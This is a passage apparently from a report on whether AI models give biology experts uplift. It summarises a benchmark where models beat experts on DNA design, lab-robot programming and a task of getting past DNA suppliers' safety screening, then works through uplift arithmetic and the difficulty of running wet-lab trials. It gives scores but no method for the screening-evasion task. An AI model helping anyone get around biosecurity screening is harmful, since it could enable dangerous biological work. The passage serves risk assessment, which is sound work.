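AI agents have also outscored experts on practical computer tasks. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three tasks that combine biology with programming. The experts had a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming. They had up to five hours for each task and couldn't use AI.

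| Task | Number of experts | Experts' average score | Range of models' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Getting past suppliers' safety checks | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 |

Every model that produced usable results beat the median expert. The models did worst on the task about safety checks, which has no published method and requires some original thinking. Half of them refused all or nearly all of that task, so the range in the table comes from only four models.

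The experts' scores varied widely. On the DNA design task, the twelve experts averaged 0.33, but five of them did at least as well as a model that scored 0.75. The other seven must therefore have scored close to zero. The median expert was one of those seven, so a model could beat the median with a very low score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the format was partly responsible. The researchers had asked for computer code, whereas an expert would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand, and several experts lost marks for programming errors. These experts probably knew more about designing DNA than they showed in the test. The comparison is fairer for the robot task, since people normally control such robots with code.

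In a small laboratory test of the robot task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a robot, and a person loaded them and reported any error messages back to the model. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This is good evidence that the instructions worked, but the test had no comparison group without AI, and the person's role was deliberately limited to assisting the model.

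### Helping an expert and beating one

A model helps an expert when it supplies something the expert lacks and the expert recognises it as correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert solves 40% of a set of problems and a model solves 60%. If they succeed on different problems at random, and the expert can always tell which answer is right, together they solve:

**1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.60) = 76%**

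An expert who distrusts the model and never changes an answer still scores 40%, while one who always accepts the model's answer scores 60%, and their own knowledge contributes nothing.

If the model instead solved only 30%, an expert with good judgement would still improve from 40% to 58%, because the model would sometimes succeed where the expert failed. An expert who always deferred to it would fall to 30%. A model can therefore help experts even when it scores below them, and outscoring them doesn't guarantee that it will help. Experts may gain most in a neighbouring field, where they have more to learn than in their own but still know enough to check the model's advice.

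### The missing laboratory trial

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of trained scientists doing wet-lab work with and without AI. The case for expert uplift therefore lacks the kind of evidence that now exists for novices, but nobody has shown that the uplift is small either.

Such a trial is difficult partly because experts already succeed at ordinary tasks, which leaves little room for a model to improve their success rate. Anthropic's 2024 pilot study had a similar problem, even though its eight participants did only basic laboratory work. It found no uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

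The number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a success rate of p₁ to p₂ is roughly:

**7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Researchers would need about 46 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 25% among novices, but about 196 in each group to detect a rise from 80% to 90% among experts. The largest laboratory trial with novices had 153 participants, each of whom could work for up to 156 hours. If 392 experts each worked 156 hours at $40 an hour, which is what Liu and colleagues paid anyone who used the full five hours, their pay alone would come to about $2.4 million, and few employers would release that many scientists for a month.

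Researchers could reduce these numbers by having each expert work under both conditions, or by measuring time instead of success. They could also choose harder tasks, but some of those take months, and by the end the model would be out of date.

Harder tasks are also more likely to be dangerous. Even for its written study, OpenAI checked participants' criminal records, had them sign confidentiality agreements and took away the experts' phones. It limited the number of participants partly to avoid exposing more people to sensitive information. A laboratory trial would give trained people practice as well as information. Harmless substitutes reduce this danger, but experts may find them too easy, and success with a substitute may be weak evidence of success with a more difficult agent.

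A comparison group without AI may also become harder to arrange. Few experts in OpenAI's study had used language models much, so working without one was normal for them. Scientists who now rely on a model every day might do worse than usual if researchers took it away, and the test would then overstate how much the model helps a new user.

Studying scientists during their ordinary, legitimate research would be safer. Researchers could randomly allow or forbid AI for each new experiment, then record how long the experiment took and how many attempts it needed. With enough experiments, this would measure how much AI speeds up trained people in a real laboratory. It would be less informative about an expert working in secret on something unfamiliar, without colleagues to ask.
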